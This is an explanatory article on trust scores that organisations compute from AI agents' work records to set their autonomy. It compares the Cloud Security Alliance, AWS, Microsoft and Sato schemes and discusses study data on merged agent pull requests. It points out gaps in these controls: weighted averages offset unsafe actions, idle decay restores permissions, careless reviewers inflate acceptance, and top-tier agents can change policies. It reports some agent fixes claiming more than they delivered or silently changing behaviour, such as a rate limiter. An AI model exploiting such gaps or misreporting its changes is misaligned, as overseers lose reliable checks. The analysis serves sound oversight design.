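# Trust Scores for AI Agents Built from Their Work Records

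## What a trust score for an AI agent is

A trust score for an AI agent is a number, or a small set of numbers, that an organisation computes from the agent's past work and uses to decide how much to rely on it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps, such as reading files, running commands, editing code, sending messages or issuing refunds. Most of the evidence about these scores comes from agents that write software, because their work leaves detailed public records.

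The scores address the problem of how often an agent should ask for permission. An agent that asks before every action saves its user little work, but one that never asks can delete a database before anyone notices. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that this prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another problem, approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, but the high approval rate could also mean that people are approving them without reading.

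Anthropic's remedy lets the model make the permission decisions, with safeguards that check actions before they run. A trust score instead applies to the agent as a whole. The organisation reviews weeks of the agent's work and, if the record is good enough, raises its autonomy level, the set of actions it may take without prior human approval. Raising the level is called a promotion, and lowering it a demotion. *Trust score architecture*, by a practitioner who blogs as poojithamarreddy, gives a typical rule. The agent's scope widens once its trust score has stayed above 85% for 60 days, it has not violated its constraints for 30 days, and it causes no more regressions (things that used to work and now fail) than human developers do.

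### What goes into the record

Suppose a coding agent spends a week working on an online shop's software. It opens ten pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review, and the shop's developers merge eight of them, so its acceptance rate is 80%. One of the eight contains a fault that the tests miss, and after release customers in Norway see prices without tax. Tests and reviewers had caught three other faults before release, so this escaped defect gives the agent a defect escape rate, the share of all known defects found only after release, of 25%.

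A scanner flags a line where the agent's code pastes a customer's search text straight into a database query, a pattern that attackers can exploit. This is a security finding, but it is only a possible vulnerability until somebody checks it. The agent also tries to open a password file, which its rules forbid. The system refuses, and the shop logs a blocked policy violation. If the file had opened, the shop would have logged a completed violation, which it counts separately. On Friday an engineer undoes the agent's change to the checkout page because the page has become slow, which counts as one rollback.

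Each of these entries exists because a person or a tool detected something. If there had been no customers in Norway that week, the same code would have left a cleaner record.

### Four things that go by the name of trust

The word "trust" in "trust score" can mean a person's attitude to the agent, the act of relying on it, the agent's trustworthiness, or the score itself. These distinctions are provisional because philosophers still disagree about what trust is and how it relates to reliance and monitoring (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*).

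The standard account of trust as an attitude comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. The risk begins only when someone acts on this willingness, for instance when a supervisor hands an important account to an employee. In their model, people take that step when their trust exceeds the risk they see in the situation. Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as evidence that someone is not taking a risk. By that standard, a developer who reads every line of an agent's code before merging it hardly relies on the agent, even if she speaks highly of it.

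Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, make the same distinction for machines. Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour, and workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but be too busy to switch it on. Conversely, a developer with forty open pull requests and a deadline may merge the agent's code without trusting it.

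Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, not of the person who trusts it. Mayer and colleagues divide a person's trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (wanting to do the other person good) and integrity (keeping to principles the other person finds acceptable). Because ability is specific to a domain, they insist that asking whether you trust someone also requires asking what you trust them to do. For agents, it is natural to answer by action class, a group of similar actions with similar consequences, such as editing documentation or issuing refunds.

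Ability is the easiest to apply to AI agents, and acceptance, defects and rollbacks are all evidence of it. The record of policy violations roughly corresponds to integrity. The shop's records contain no evidence of benevolence, and Lee and See doubt that the idea applies to machines, since automation at most embodies the intentions of its designers and has none of its own. They divide the reasons for trusting a machine into its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why it was built). They had autopilots and plant controllers in mind, though they had already noticed that people attribute motives to machines that talk.

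A trust score can leave open whether a language model has anything like a motive, but it can't as easily ignore the controls the agent worked under. Mayer and colleagues point out that a party may behave predictably only because of strong outside controls, and that such predictability is no reason to be vulnerable to that party once the controls are gone. If the system made it impossible for an agent to open the password file, its record of never opening the file is a poor guide to what it would do if it could.

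*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) defines trustworthiness and warranted trust for AI. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract, meaning an explicit or implicit statement of what it is supposed to do, if it is capable of keeping that contract. A person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If a user trusts a model because its interface looks expensive, making the model worse behind the same interface would not change the user's trust, so that trust is unwarranted even if the original model was good. Researchers can therefore test whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. The size of the change in trust indicates how far it was warranted.

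Jacovi and colleagues distinguish trust in a model's reasoning from trust in its outward behaviour, such as patients' trust in a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. A trust score supports the second kind, which they argue is essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. A manager who lets an agent work unsupervised because it scored 91 is therefore relying on the reviewers, the scanner, the people who answer customer complaints, and whoever chose the formula.

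An organisation should aim to trust agents only where they are trustworthy. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls having more trust "a stupid aim". She wants more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, which means judging whether people are competent, honest and reliable in particular respects. For example, she would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach children to read, but never to drive the school minibus. Her lecture on audit, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, adds that other people's trust is not evidence of trustworthiness. 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can be wrong, despite the advertiser's claim that they can't. An agent's acceptance rate counts other people's decisions to accept its work, so it is evidence about the agent only to the extent that those people checked.

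Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits the thing being trusted, and these terms apply fairly well to scores. Calibration is the match between trust and actual capability. Resolution is how finely trust separates levels of capability. If careful and careless agents all score between 94 and 97, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. A single yearly average for an agent that both fixes typos and migrates databases has very little specificity.

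### Two agents with the same score

Suppose an agent has updated the shop's software libraries two hundred times without a known fault, and is in fact trustworthy for this work. Its score is high, but the lead developer still doesn't trust it or rely on it. She reads every line because a different tool once broke everything. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) has a two-by-two table in which this case counts as unwarranted distrust. Lee and See call the resulting behaviour disuse, and mention paper-mill operators who undermined the benefit of automatic controllers by rejecting them.

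A score is useful here because it gives the developer a reason to read less. If the work were payment code, though, she might trust the agent just as much and keep reading because the stakes were higher, which is sensible on Mayer and colleagues' model. A colleague watching her could not tell whether she kept reading because of the stakes or because she trusted the agent less.

The other agent's pull requests are accepted because nobody checks them. Reviewers approve them within seconds, nobody traces complaints back to the change that caused them, and the scanner stopped working in March. The agent's record therefore shows 100% acceptance and no escaped defects, scanner findings or rollbacks. Its score is at least as good as the library updater's.

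Strictly speaking, nobody trusts this second agent. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust does not exist where a person perceives no risk. Mayer and colleagues follow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann in using "confidence" for someone who never considers the alternative, like a person who leaves the house each morning without a weapon. People still rely on the agent heavily, and that can end badly. Lee and See recall the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. A score based on how seldom the crew intervened would have been perfect for nearly all of that day.

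The test that Jacovi and colleagues propose for trust also works on a trust score. The test is to replace the agent's model with a worse one, without announcing the change, and see whether the score falls. If the approvals keep coming and the score does not change, it was not tracking the agent.

### Repeatable and right

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for their tests, where it is easy to confuse with repeatability. For example, Lee and See report two figures for the Interpersonal Trust Scale, a questionnaire that is supposed to measure how inclined a person is to trust others. Its internal consistency, roughly how well its questions agree with one another, is 0.76, and its test-retest reliability, the match between results seven months apart, is 0.56. A perfect score on either would be 1. Both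 figures concern repeatability. A questionnaire about shoe size would easily have a higher test-retest reliability without measuring trust. Showing that the scale measures trust requires evidence about how high and low scorers actually behave.

A trust score for an agent is more repeatable than any questionnaire, because the same formula applied to the same log gives the same result each time. But if nobody checks the agent's work, a score of 91 consistently measures the reviewers' inattention.

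Jacovi and colleagues list the conditions that must hold before data can count as evidence that a model is trustworthy, and each is easy to break in the shop. The data must be accurate and representative, but a merged pull request is recorded as good work even if the reviewer missed a fault, and last month's typo fixes may be nothing like next month's database migration. The source of the data must not change much over time, but the shop may switch its agent to a new model overnight. The metric must also represent the contract, so that a good result implies the model can keep the contract and a bad result implies it can't.

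The last condition is probably the hardest to meet, because "do the work well and stay within your limits" has many parts and a score can cover only some of them. Jacovi and colleagues see the same difficulty with fairness, which has several formal measures that each capture a different aspect. No solution satisfies all of them.

Combining the parts into one number requires a further assumption about how much each part counts relative to the others. O'Neill points out that school league tables, which rank schools by counting exam passes above a certain grade, treat marks in all subjects as equivalent, and that this goes well beyond the evidence. Whoever designs a composite trust score must similarly decide how many merged pull requests make up for opening one password file, or that no number does.

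### Where the idea comes from

Online marketplaces such as eBay made reputation scores familiar by letting buyers and sellers rate each other so that strangers could do business. Lee and See note that reputation lets people form trust without direct contact, and it can do so even when it is false. They cite work on warning systems in which people responded more slowly after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect.

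Software teams contributed the practice of counting results. Many of them follow the DORA metrics, named after the DevOps Research and Assessment programme, which include how often a team releases software and what share of its releases cause a failure. Poojithamarreddy's post begins with someone pulling up a DORA dashboard and presents the trust score as a way to act on such measurements. But delivery metrics describe the combined results of a team, its tests and its reviewers, while a trust score assigns the credit or blame for those results to one agent.

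The idea of starting trust at zero comes from computer security. Under zero trust, which John Kindervag developed and the US standards institute NIST later codified, no user or system is trusted by default, wherever it is on the network. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) extends this to AI agents, which must earn trust through their behaviour and continue to be verified afterwards. Accepted recommendations, security tests and a history free of critical incidents all count towards promotion.

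The two halves of that idea conflict a little, because "never trust, always verify", taken literally, gives no credit for a good history, while promotion depends on one. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable regardless of monitoring. By that definition, an agent that is always monitored has earned something slightly different from trust, which is permission to act before anyone checks. The Cloud Security Alliance keeps monitoring in place even at its highest autonomy level, where any significant incident triggers automatic demotion.

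## How existing schemes turn records into permissions

Four designs from 2026 describe in some detail how an agent's record becomes a set of permissions. All of them come from people who propose or sell ways of controlling agents, so they show what an organisation could do but are poor evidence that it works.

The Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework lists conditions for each promotion and computes no overall score. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a pattern for Amazon's cloud customers in which a score from 0 to 100 determines how much an agent may do. In April, Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* presented open-source software for controlling agents, with a scale from 0 to 1000. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes a design that keeps five separate scores and uses them mainly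 to advise a human. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF lists it as an individual draft and has not adopted it as a standard.

### From read-only to acting alone

Three of the designs have four levels. Microsoft calls its levels rings, and *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) compares them to a processor's privilege rings, which keep ordinary programs away from the core of the operating system.

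| Scheme | Lowest level | Second level | Third level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Intern: reads and reports | Junior: proposes, and a human approves every action | Senior: acts, then notifies people | Principal: acts alone within its domain |
| AWS | T1 (0–40): reads and lists | T2 (41–70): writes, and a human approves high-risk actions | T3 (71–90): executes and modifies, with anomalies flagged for review | T4 (91–100): full access, with an audit afterwards |
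| Microsoft's toolkit, from mosiddi | Ring 3 (below 400): reads, in a sandbox | Ring 2 (from 400): standard tools | Ring 1 (from 700): elevated tools, coordinates other agents | Ring 0 (from 900): full system access, can change policies |

The schemes' levels aren't equivalent. A Junior agent needs approval for every action, while an agent on AWS's second tier needs it only for high-risk ones, so how much the AWS agent can do without approval depends largely on who decides which actions are high-risk. Ring 0 includes the right to change policies, which could let Microsoft's most trusted agents rewrite the rules that restrict them.

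Sato uses mandates instead of such a ladder. A mandate is a credential in which a person sets out what an agent may do, and it has a ceiling of 1, 2 or 3. The scores lead to recommendations to raise or lower that ceiling.

### Gates and weights

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, an agent must pass five gates for each promotion. The performance gate requires at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior, so an agent needs at least fourteen weeks to become a Principal. It also requires accuracy above 95% for promotion to Senior and above 99% for promotion to Principal. The security gate begins with a vulnerability assessment and a configuration audit, then adds penetration testing for Senior and adversarial testing for Principal. The business gate requires evidence that the agent is valuable, and the incident gate requires a history without critical incidents.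 Finally, named people must approve the promotion: the technical and business owners every time, the security team from Senior upwards, and a risk committee for Principal.

An agent that fails one gate stays at its current level, however well it does on the others. The Alliance defines the 95% threshold in two ways. Its description of the Junior level requires people to accept more than 95% of the agent's recommendations, while its table of gates requires more than 95% accuracy. The two measures differ whenever a reviewer accepts a faulty recommendation.

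AWS adds things up instead. Its score covers the agent's last 50 actions and has five parts:

- Accuracy, meaning whether tasks came out as expected, counts for 25%.
- Safety, which covers respecting boundaries and using only permitted tools, counts for 20%.
- Consistency, meaning that the agent uses its tools in much the same pattern as before, counts for 20%.
- Compliance, which includes the quality of the agent's reasoning before it acts, counts for 20%.
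- Efficiency, meaning few needless retries and little waste, counts for 15%.

Operators' decisions enter through the safety figure. The share of proposed actions that they reject sets a cap on it, so if they reject 30%, safety can't exceed 70. Suppose an agent is at that cap and has 100 on everything else. Its score is

0.25 × 100 + 0.20 × 70 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.15 × 100 = 94.

The top tier begins at 91, but promotion into any tier requires five points more than its lower limit, so an agent needs 96 to enter the top tier. An agent with a score of 94 can't enter, but it stays if it is already there, because demotion happens only at 91. This gap, which engineers call hysteresis, is meant to stop an agent near a boundary from flipping back and forth between tiers.

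By the same calculation, operators can reject 20% of an otherwise perfect agent's proposals before its score drops below 96, and 45% before it drops below 91. They may have little to reject on the top tier, since AWS gives agents there full access and audits them afterwards. The cap probably matters most on the second tier, where people still approve high-risk actions.

### What an average hides

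If the agent's safety figure falls to zero and everything else stays at 100, the weighted score is 80. That puts the agent in the tier AWS calls "Trusted" and exceeds the 76 needed for promotion into it.

A weighted average lets good results on one dimension offset bad results on another at a fixed rate. In AWS's formula, losing ten points of safety lowers the score by two points, which the agent can regain with eight more points of accuracy or about thirteen more points of efficiency. An agent that oversteps its limits more often can therefore keep the same score by retrying less.

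AWS deals with this by setting a minimum safety score as well as counting safety in the average. An agent that falls below the minimum moves down at once, whatever its total, so high efficiency can't offset the low safety score. But AWS doesn't give the minimum. In the example above, the agent whose operators reject 30% of its proposals would lose its place in the top tier if the minimum were 75, but keep it if the minimum were 60.

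Requiring a minimum average score can still miss a rare disaster. AWS doesn't publish its safety formula, but if the score were the percentage of safe actions among the last fifty, an agent whose only unsafe action was deleting a customer database would score 98. Rules about single events cover some of these cases. AWS demotes an agent when it detects an injection, which is text planted to hijack the agent. One unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test also prevents the release of a new version of the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly requires zero critical incidents.

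Microsoft's toolkit has a similar weakness and a similar fix. Its *Trust Score Calibration Guide* weights policy compliance at 35%, task success at 25%, the absence of anomalies at 25% and a valid identity at 15%. Each policy violation takes 50 points off a compliance score of 1000, which lowers the overall score by 17.5. An ordinary failed task takes 100 points off the task score, which lowers the overall score by 25, more than breaking a rule does. Twenty violations bring compliance down to zero, but an agent with perfect scores on everything else still has 650 overall. Under the guide's most cautious settings, which Microsoft recommends for regulated industries, an agent needs only 600 to write data.

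A separate limit would probably apply to this agent. According to mosiddi, the toolkit automatically restricts an agent's capabilities once more than 1% of its actions violate policy, and twenty violations in a thousand actions is a rate of 2%.

Of these schemes, Sato's draft relies least on averages. It scores five dimensions from 0 to 1: whether the agent's stated confidence is justified, whether it asks for help at the right moments, whether it reaches its goals, whether it avoids decisions it later has to reverse, and whether it adapts after a refusal. It also defines a composite, with weights of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%, but only as a readable summary for people. The composite may not be the sole basis for any automated change of authority, and a recommendation to promote requires all five scores to reach their thresholds. Sato's reason is that different weaknesses call for different responses.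 For example, an overconfident agent that reaches its goals needs different handling from a well-calibrated one that keeps having to undo its work.

Separate scores don't help if one of them measures the wrong thing. Sato's most heavily weighted dimension is meant to measure whether an agent knows what it doesn't know, but it compares the agent's confidence with whether the access rules permitted its action. A permitted action can still be a mistake, so an agent that confidently sends a permitted refund to the wrong customer improves its score on this dimension.

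### Several formulas in one toolkit

The calibration guide is one of several accounts of how Microsoft's toolkit computes trust. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification for every version of the software, uses five dimensions instead of the guide's four. Policy compliance and security posture count for 25% each, output quality for 20%, and resource efficiency and cooperation with other agents for 15% each. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025) gives the same weights but labels them as defaults.

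Microsoft's tutorial *Trust and Identity* lists four components with weights of 25, 20, 15 and 25%, which add up to 85%. If that list is complete, a perfect agent scores 850 and never reaches the top ring. The default settings of *agentmesh*, the toolkit's package for the programming language Rust, include no weights. Its code adds 10 points for a success and subtracts 50 for a failure. In an example on the page for *agentmesh-platform*, the Python package, one compliant task raises an agent's score by 18 points, from 820 to 838.

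For an agent with a perfect record, one ordinary failed task lowers the score by 25 points under the guide, 20 under the specification and 50 in the Rust package.

The specification's 20 comes from a moving average. Each new piece of evidence has a value between 0 (bad) and 1 (good), and moves the dimension's score a tenth of the way towards that value:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × new value.

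One failure lowers a perfect output quality score from 1 to 0.9, and since quality counts for a fifth of the total, the agent loses 20 points out of 1000. The method smooths out noise, but earlier results soon lose their influence. Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* explains that a successful task counts as good evidence for both output quality and policy compliance. If a violation counts as 0, it lowers a perfect compliance score to 0.9, and seven successful tasks then restore more than half of the loss, even if none of them involved the rule that the agent broke.

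The boundaries vary too. Ring 2 begins at 400 in mosiddi's post and at 500 in the identity tutorial. The monitoring tutorial lists agents between 200 and 399 as "under observation" but also says that any agent below 300 is revoked, so an agent with 250 is both. mosiddi writes that new agents start in Ring 3 and earn their way up, but the specification gives them a starting score of 500, which is already in Ring 2.

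The toolkit is a public preview with adjustable settings, so much of this disorder may be normal for new software. Still, one of its trust scores, such as 720, means little unless you know which formula produced it.

### Moving up and down

In AWS's pattern, every new agent starts on the lowest tier, however well it did in tests. It moves up only if its score stays above the promotion threshold for the whole window of 50 actions. A busy agent could do that in an afternoon, and 50 clean actions are weak evidence that an agent has no rare faults.

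The Cloud Security Alliance's scheme measures experience in weeks, which creates the opposite weakness. An agent that made only three recommendations in a month, all of them good, would meet both the minimum time and the 95% requirement. Microsoft's guide requires seven days of observation before each promotion and caps gains at 50 points a day. An agent starts at 600 if the organisation has verified its human sponsor, so it could reach the highest tier in two weeks, though the guide describes that tier as being for agents with a long track record.

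Sato requires at least 20 sessions for each dimension. No dimension may be declining, and the agent must have had no strongly negative event in the past 30 days. In the draft's worked example, a travel-booking agent earns a recommendation for promotion after 30 sessions. By then, its score for asking for help at the right moments is 0.88, based on three requests.

The Cloud Security Alliance's framework and Sato's draft both require a person's signature for every promotion, and Sato's draft doesn't let operators disable this requirement. AWS describes no such step, and in its pattern a sustained score seems to be enough. Sato's draft does let an agent gain access to sensitive data without anyone approving it at the time. Operators may write rules that grant this access once certain scores pass a set value, as long as the data is covered by the agent's mandate, which a person sets.

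Demotion is usually faster than promotion. AWS narrows the agent's permissions as soon as safety drops below the floor, and restores the last version known to be stable. Microsoft's guide restricts an agent to read-only access when its score falls below 500, with a manual review within 24 hours, and suspends it below 300.

Sato's draft is inconsistent about which reductions operators can automate. The introduction lets them automate reductions after strongly negative events. The detailed rules allow automation only for the least urgent reductions and require human approval for the urgent ones, so an agent that has just committed a serious violation could keep its authority until someone responds. Requiring approval may be justified, because cutting off an agent halfway through a booking can also do harm, but Sato doesn't argue this. The draft also partly breaks its own rule about the composite,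 because a composite that has fallen far enough through inactivity can by itself trigger a recommended reduction, which an operator may have set to take effect automatically.

### Decay

Scores in Microsoft's toolkit and in Sato's draft also change when the agent does nothing. Sato's aim is to stop an agent from earning a high score early and living off it indefinitely. Without new evidence, each score moves towards a baseline, which is the score of an agent with no history and is normally 0.5. The speed depends on a half-life, the time in which the distance to the baseline halves. For a starting score s, a baseline b and a half-life H, the score after t idle days is

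b + (s − b) × 2^(−t/H).

An agent with a score of 0.9, a baseline of 0.5 and a half-life of 60 days starts 0.4 above the baseline. After 60 idle days, that distance halves to 0.2 and the score falls to 0.7. After 120 idle days, the score is 0.6. Sato's default half-lives range from 30 days for reaching goals to 60 days for justified confidence. The draft requires only that the distance from the baseline at least halve after one half-life. In its worked example, a score of 0.87 with a half-life of 30 days falls only to 0.685 after 45 idle days, while the formula gives 0.63.

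Two of Sato's rules contradict each other for scores below the baseline. A score must not increase without new evidence, yet a score below the baseline decays towards it, "improving". Under the second rule, an agent with a score of 0.2 and a half-life of 30 days would have 0.425 after 60 days of inactivity. If the operator's threshold for reducing authority were 0.4, the agent would be back above it without completing a single task. Inactivity couldn't earn the agent a promotion if that required a score above 0.5, but it would remove most of the effect of the agent's bad record from the score.

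Microsoft's guide has a similar rule that resets an agent's behaviour score to 500 after 30 days without an anomaly, so an agent with a lower score could raise it to 500 by doing nothing. Read literally, the rule would also cut the score of an agent with a perfect record from 1000 to 500, which Microsoft presumably doesn't intend.

It would be safer to follow Sato's first rule and let high scores sink over time, but keep low ones until there is new evidence. Old failures are as out of date as old successes, which is a reason to let low scores fade too. But if a low score fades too soon, an agent that nobody has repaired gets its permissions back, whereas a high score that fades too soon only means that people have to approve some actions the agent could have handled alone.

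Microsoft's specification avoids this problem because its scores only fall, but they fall fast. Suppose an agent with 800 points stops work at 6 p.m. on Friday and starts again at 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later. Under the guide it still has 800, since decay begins only after seven idle days. Under Microsoft's specification it loses two points an hour, which leaves it with 676 and drops it out of the "trusted" tier. The *agentmesh* package sets an hourly multiplier of 0.95, and if the code applies that to the whole score, the agent has about 33 points left. The specification also suggests automatically revoking an agent's credentials when its score falls below 300. A new agent that starts at 500 and receives no work would fall below that threshold in just over four days.

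An unchanged language model doesn't lose skill through lack of practice the way an employee does. The model, its instructions or the systems it works on may change, but the number of idle days is only a rough measure of those changes. AWS describes no decay of trust over time. Instead, whenever somebody changes the agent's prompt, configuration or tools, the new version must pass a set of tests before release. A provider's silent update to the underlying model might not trigger those tests, but AWS also mixes seeded tests, which are cases with a known right answer, into the agent's live work, and these could reveal the difference.

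### Where the thresholds come from

None of the four designs comes with data showing that agents above a threshold go on to cause less harm than agents below it.

The Cloud Security Alliance comes closest to giving evidence for its thresholds, with a story about an unnamed healthcare IT team. The team's agent spent two weeks reading and reporting, then four weeks making recommendations. People approved more than 95% of the recommendations without changes, so at least one agent can meet the 95% threshold. But the story ends before the agent acts alone, which is when a badly set threshold would do damage. The Alliance offers no evidence for its minimum times or its 99% figure.

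AWS calls its weights and tier boundaries a "starting template" and gives no results from using them. mosiddi warns users of Microsoft's toolkit to review and adapt the sample policies before relying on them. Microsoft reports in its launch post that scoring with decay "turned out to be a much better model" than a simple division into trusted and untrusted, but doesn't describe a comparison. The post also mentions more than 9,500 software tests, which can show that the code does what its developers intended, but not that 700 is the right score for giving an agent more powerful tools. *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) checks Microsoft's own toolkit against the Cloud Security Alliance's framework. Microsoft says the assessment is neither a certification nor an outside audit, and even a perfect match would show only that two proposals agree.

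Sato gives a one-line reason for each weight and half-life, calls the numbers in the worked example illustrative, and lets the operator set the promotion thresholds.

An organisation can set some of these rules without data, such as "zero critical incidents" and "one unauthorised tool call blocks the release", because they state what it refuses to accept. Choosing numbers such as 91, 700 or 60 days requires data on how agents behave. If a company lowered AWS's top boundary from 91 to 88, more of its agents would work without supervision, and it would have no published figures for estimating how many more incidents to expect.

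## What human acceptance shows

The Cloud Security Alliance's gates and AWS's score both depend partly on people's decisions about an agent's proposals. These decisions contain information about the agent, but they also depend on how carefully people check, which proposals the software sends them for approval, and who is allowed to approve them.

### Four acceptance rates

Suppose the online shop's agent opens 100 pull requests in three months. Reviewers approve 85 of them. The shop merges 80 of those. The other five clash with other work, and nobody goes back to them. Reviewers rewrite parts of 20 before merging, so 60 go in exactly as the agent wrote them. Six months later, 70 of the 80 are still in use. The agent's acceptance rate is 85, 80, 60 or 70%, depending on whether the shop counts the changes that people approved, merged, accepted unedited or kept.

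Counting only unedited changes stops an agent from getting credit for a reviewer's repairs, but it also counts a change as a failure if the reviewer corrected only a comma. The healthcare team in the Alliance's story used this stricter count, while the framework's text requires only acceptance. The share of changes still in use is closest to what the shop cares about, but it is available half a year too late for most decisions about permissions.

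The acceptance rate also depends on whether it counts proposals that nobody has decided on. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 pull requests in which coding agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. Projects had merged 625 of these, closed 480 without merging them, and left 157 open. The acceptance rate is 57% if the open ones are excluded, as Qi and colleagues do, and 50% if they are included. Excluding them is reasonable, but it makes an agent look better if people ignore its proposals instead of rejecting them.

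Approval and merging differ in practice too. Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 pull requests from agents with 953 from people in five repositories. Somebody other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's, while the projects merged 41% of the agents' and 80% of the people's. The gap in merging is wider because people often merged their own work without waiting for approval. Approved requests were merged at almost the same rate, 95% for agents and 96% for people. A company that compares its agent's merge rate with its employees' may therefore be partly measuring who is allowed to merge.

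### One agent, two teams of reviewers

Suppose 10% of an agent's proposals are faulty, and reviewers wrongly reject 2% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 900 are good, and reviewers accept 882 of them. Teams differ in how many of the 100 faulty proposals they accept.

| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty proposals caught | 80% | 20% |
| Good proposals accepted | 882 | 882 |
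| Faulty proposals accepted | 20 | 80 |
| Acceptance rate | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| Faulty share of accepted work | 2.2% | 8.3% |

The agent is the same in both columns, but it passes a 95% gate only with the careless team, which lets through four times as many faults.

The Alliance's text requires 95% acceptance, but its table of gates requires 95% accuracy. Only 90% of the agent's proposals are good, so it fails the accuracy requirement with both teams, but it passes the acceptance requirement if its reviewers are careless enough.

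In general, if a share f of the proposals is faulty, and reviewers catch a share c of the faulty ones and wrongly reject a share r of the good ones, then

acceptance rate = (1 − f)(1 − r) + f(1 − c).

When r is 2%, the careful team accepts 95% of the agent's proposals only if fewer than about 4% of them are faulty. The careless team accepts 95% even when almost 17% are faulty. The careless team's acceptance rate also barely changes when the agent improves. If the share of faulty proposals falls from 10% to 5%, the acceptance rate rises from 90.2% to 94.1% with the careful team, but only from 96.2% to 97.1% with the careless one.

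Real reviewers' catch rates vary with the kind of fault. Reviewers notice a misspelt button more often than a subtle security hole, so the faults they let through are probably harder to see than the ones they stop. Their catch rates also depend on what they can see. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a reviewer may appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence needed to judge the work. In that case, acceptance reflects the reviewer and the interface as well as the agent.

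### Reputation or merit

Qi and colleagues' data show how strongly acceptance depends on an agent's history with a project. The researchers started with 71,677 pull requests that six coding agents had opened on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. All were in repositories that more than 100 users had starred. The researchers used a text filter and language models to find likely performance fixes, then checked each one by hand. This left the 1,262 fixes, in 582 repositories. The data end in October 2025, so the agents are about a year older than today's.

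The more of an agent's earlier pull requests a repository had merged, the more likely it was to merge the next one.

| The repository's history with the agent | Share of fixes accepted |
|---|---|
| Had never seen the agent | 37% |
| Had seen the agent but merged nothing | 31% |
| Had merged 1–4 of its requests | 51% |
| Had merged 5–19 | 58% |
| Had merged 20 or more | 70% |

By contrast, Qi and colleagues detected no link between acceptance and the kind of problem a fix addressed or whether it came with tests.

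One explanation is that reviewers defer to reputation. A case from the crewAI project suggests that the name on a request can matter. The coding agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated text in a prompt. A maintainer's account posted a review written by AI agents, nobody approved the change, and eight days later Devin closed the request for inactivity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and another contributor approved the change within seven minutes. This is only one case, and the project may have understood the problem better by then.

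Decisions made without comment are also consistent with deference. Repositories where people merged a fix by GitHub's agent Copilot without comment had typically merged 13 Copilot pull requests before, compared with one or two where people rejected a fix without comment. The descriptions did not differ in length, but the merged fixes replaced more old code rather than only adding new code, so Copilot's track record in the repository wasn't the only difference.

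The other explanation is that agents do better work in projects that suit them. A project with clear conventions may get better proposals and merge more of them, and people who use an agent often may learn which tasks to give it. Qi and colleagues found some evidence that the quality of a fix affects whether it is merged. They gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes without showing it the outcomes. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix from the same agent and repository. The model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, mostly because it was easier to read or added less new machinery.

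That result has two weaknesses. The model may have seen the outcomes in its training data, and reviewers may already have asked for improvements to the merged versions. The comparison is also between fixes in the same repository, so it can't explain why repositories with a longer history accept more.

Both explanations are harder to test because pull requests by Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex come from the account of the person who runs the agent, and that person usually merges them. A long run of merges may show little more than one person's habit of accepting the agent's work. Qi and colleagues warn that their count of earlier merges depends on past success, how many opportunities the agent has had and how active the project is.

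A better test would rerun merged fixes from repositories with long and short histories. If reviewers become less strict as an agent's reputation grows, more of the fixes they merge should fail. If the agent is better suited to the repositories with long histories, its merged fixes there should work at least as well as elsewhere.

Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged fixes, too few to settle the question but enough to show that a merge doesn't guarantee a fix works. They ran the code before and after each fix on three sizes of workload, 12 times per version at each size. A fix passed if it cut running time by at least 5%, by more than chance would explain, and achieved any specific improvement it claimed. Eighteen passed, three helped less than they claimed, six made no real difference, and three made the code slower.

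The researchers also generated tests for the changed lines and found that 14 of the 30 fixes changed the software's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. One of these fixes altered a rate limiter, which stops a client from calling a service too often. After the fix, the limiter let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active.

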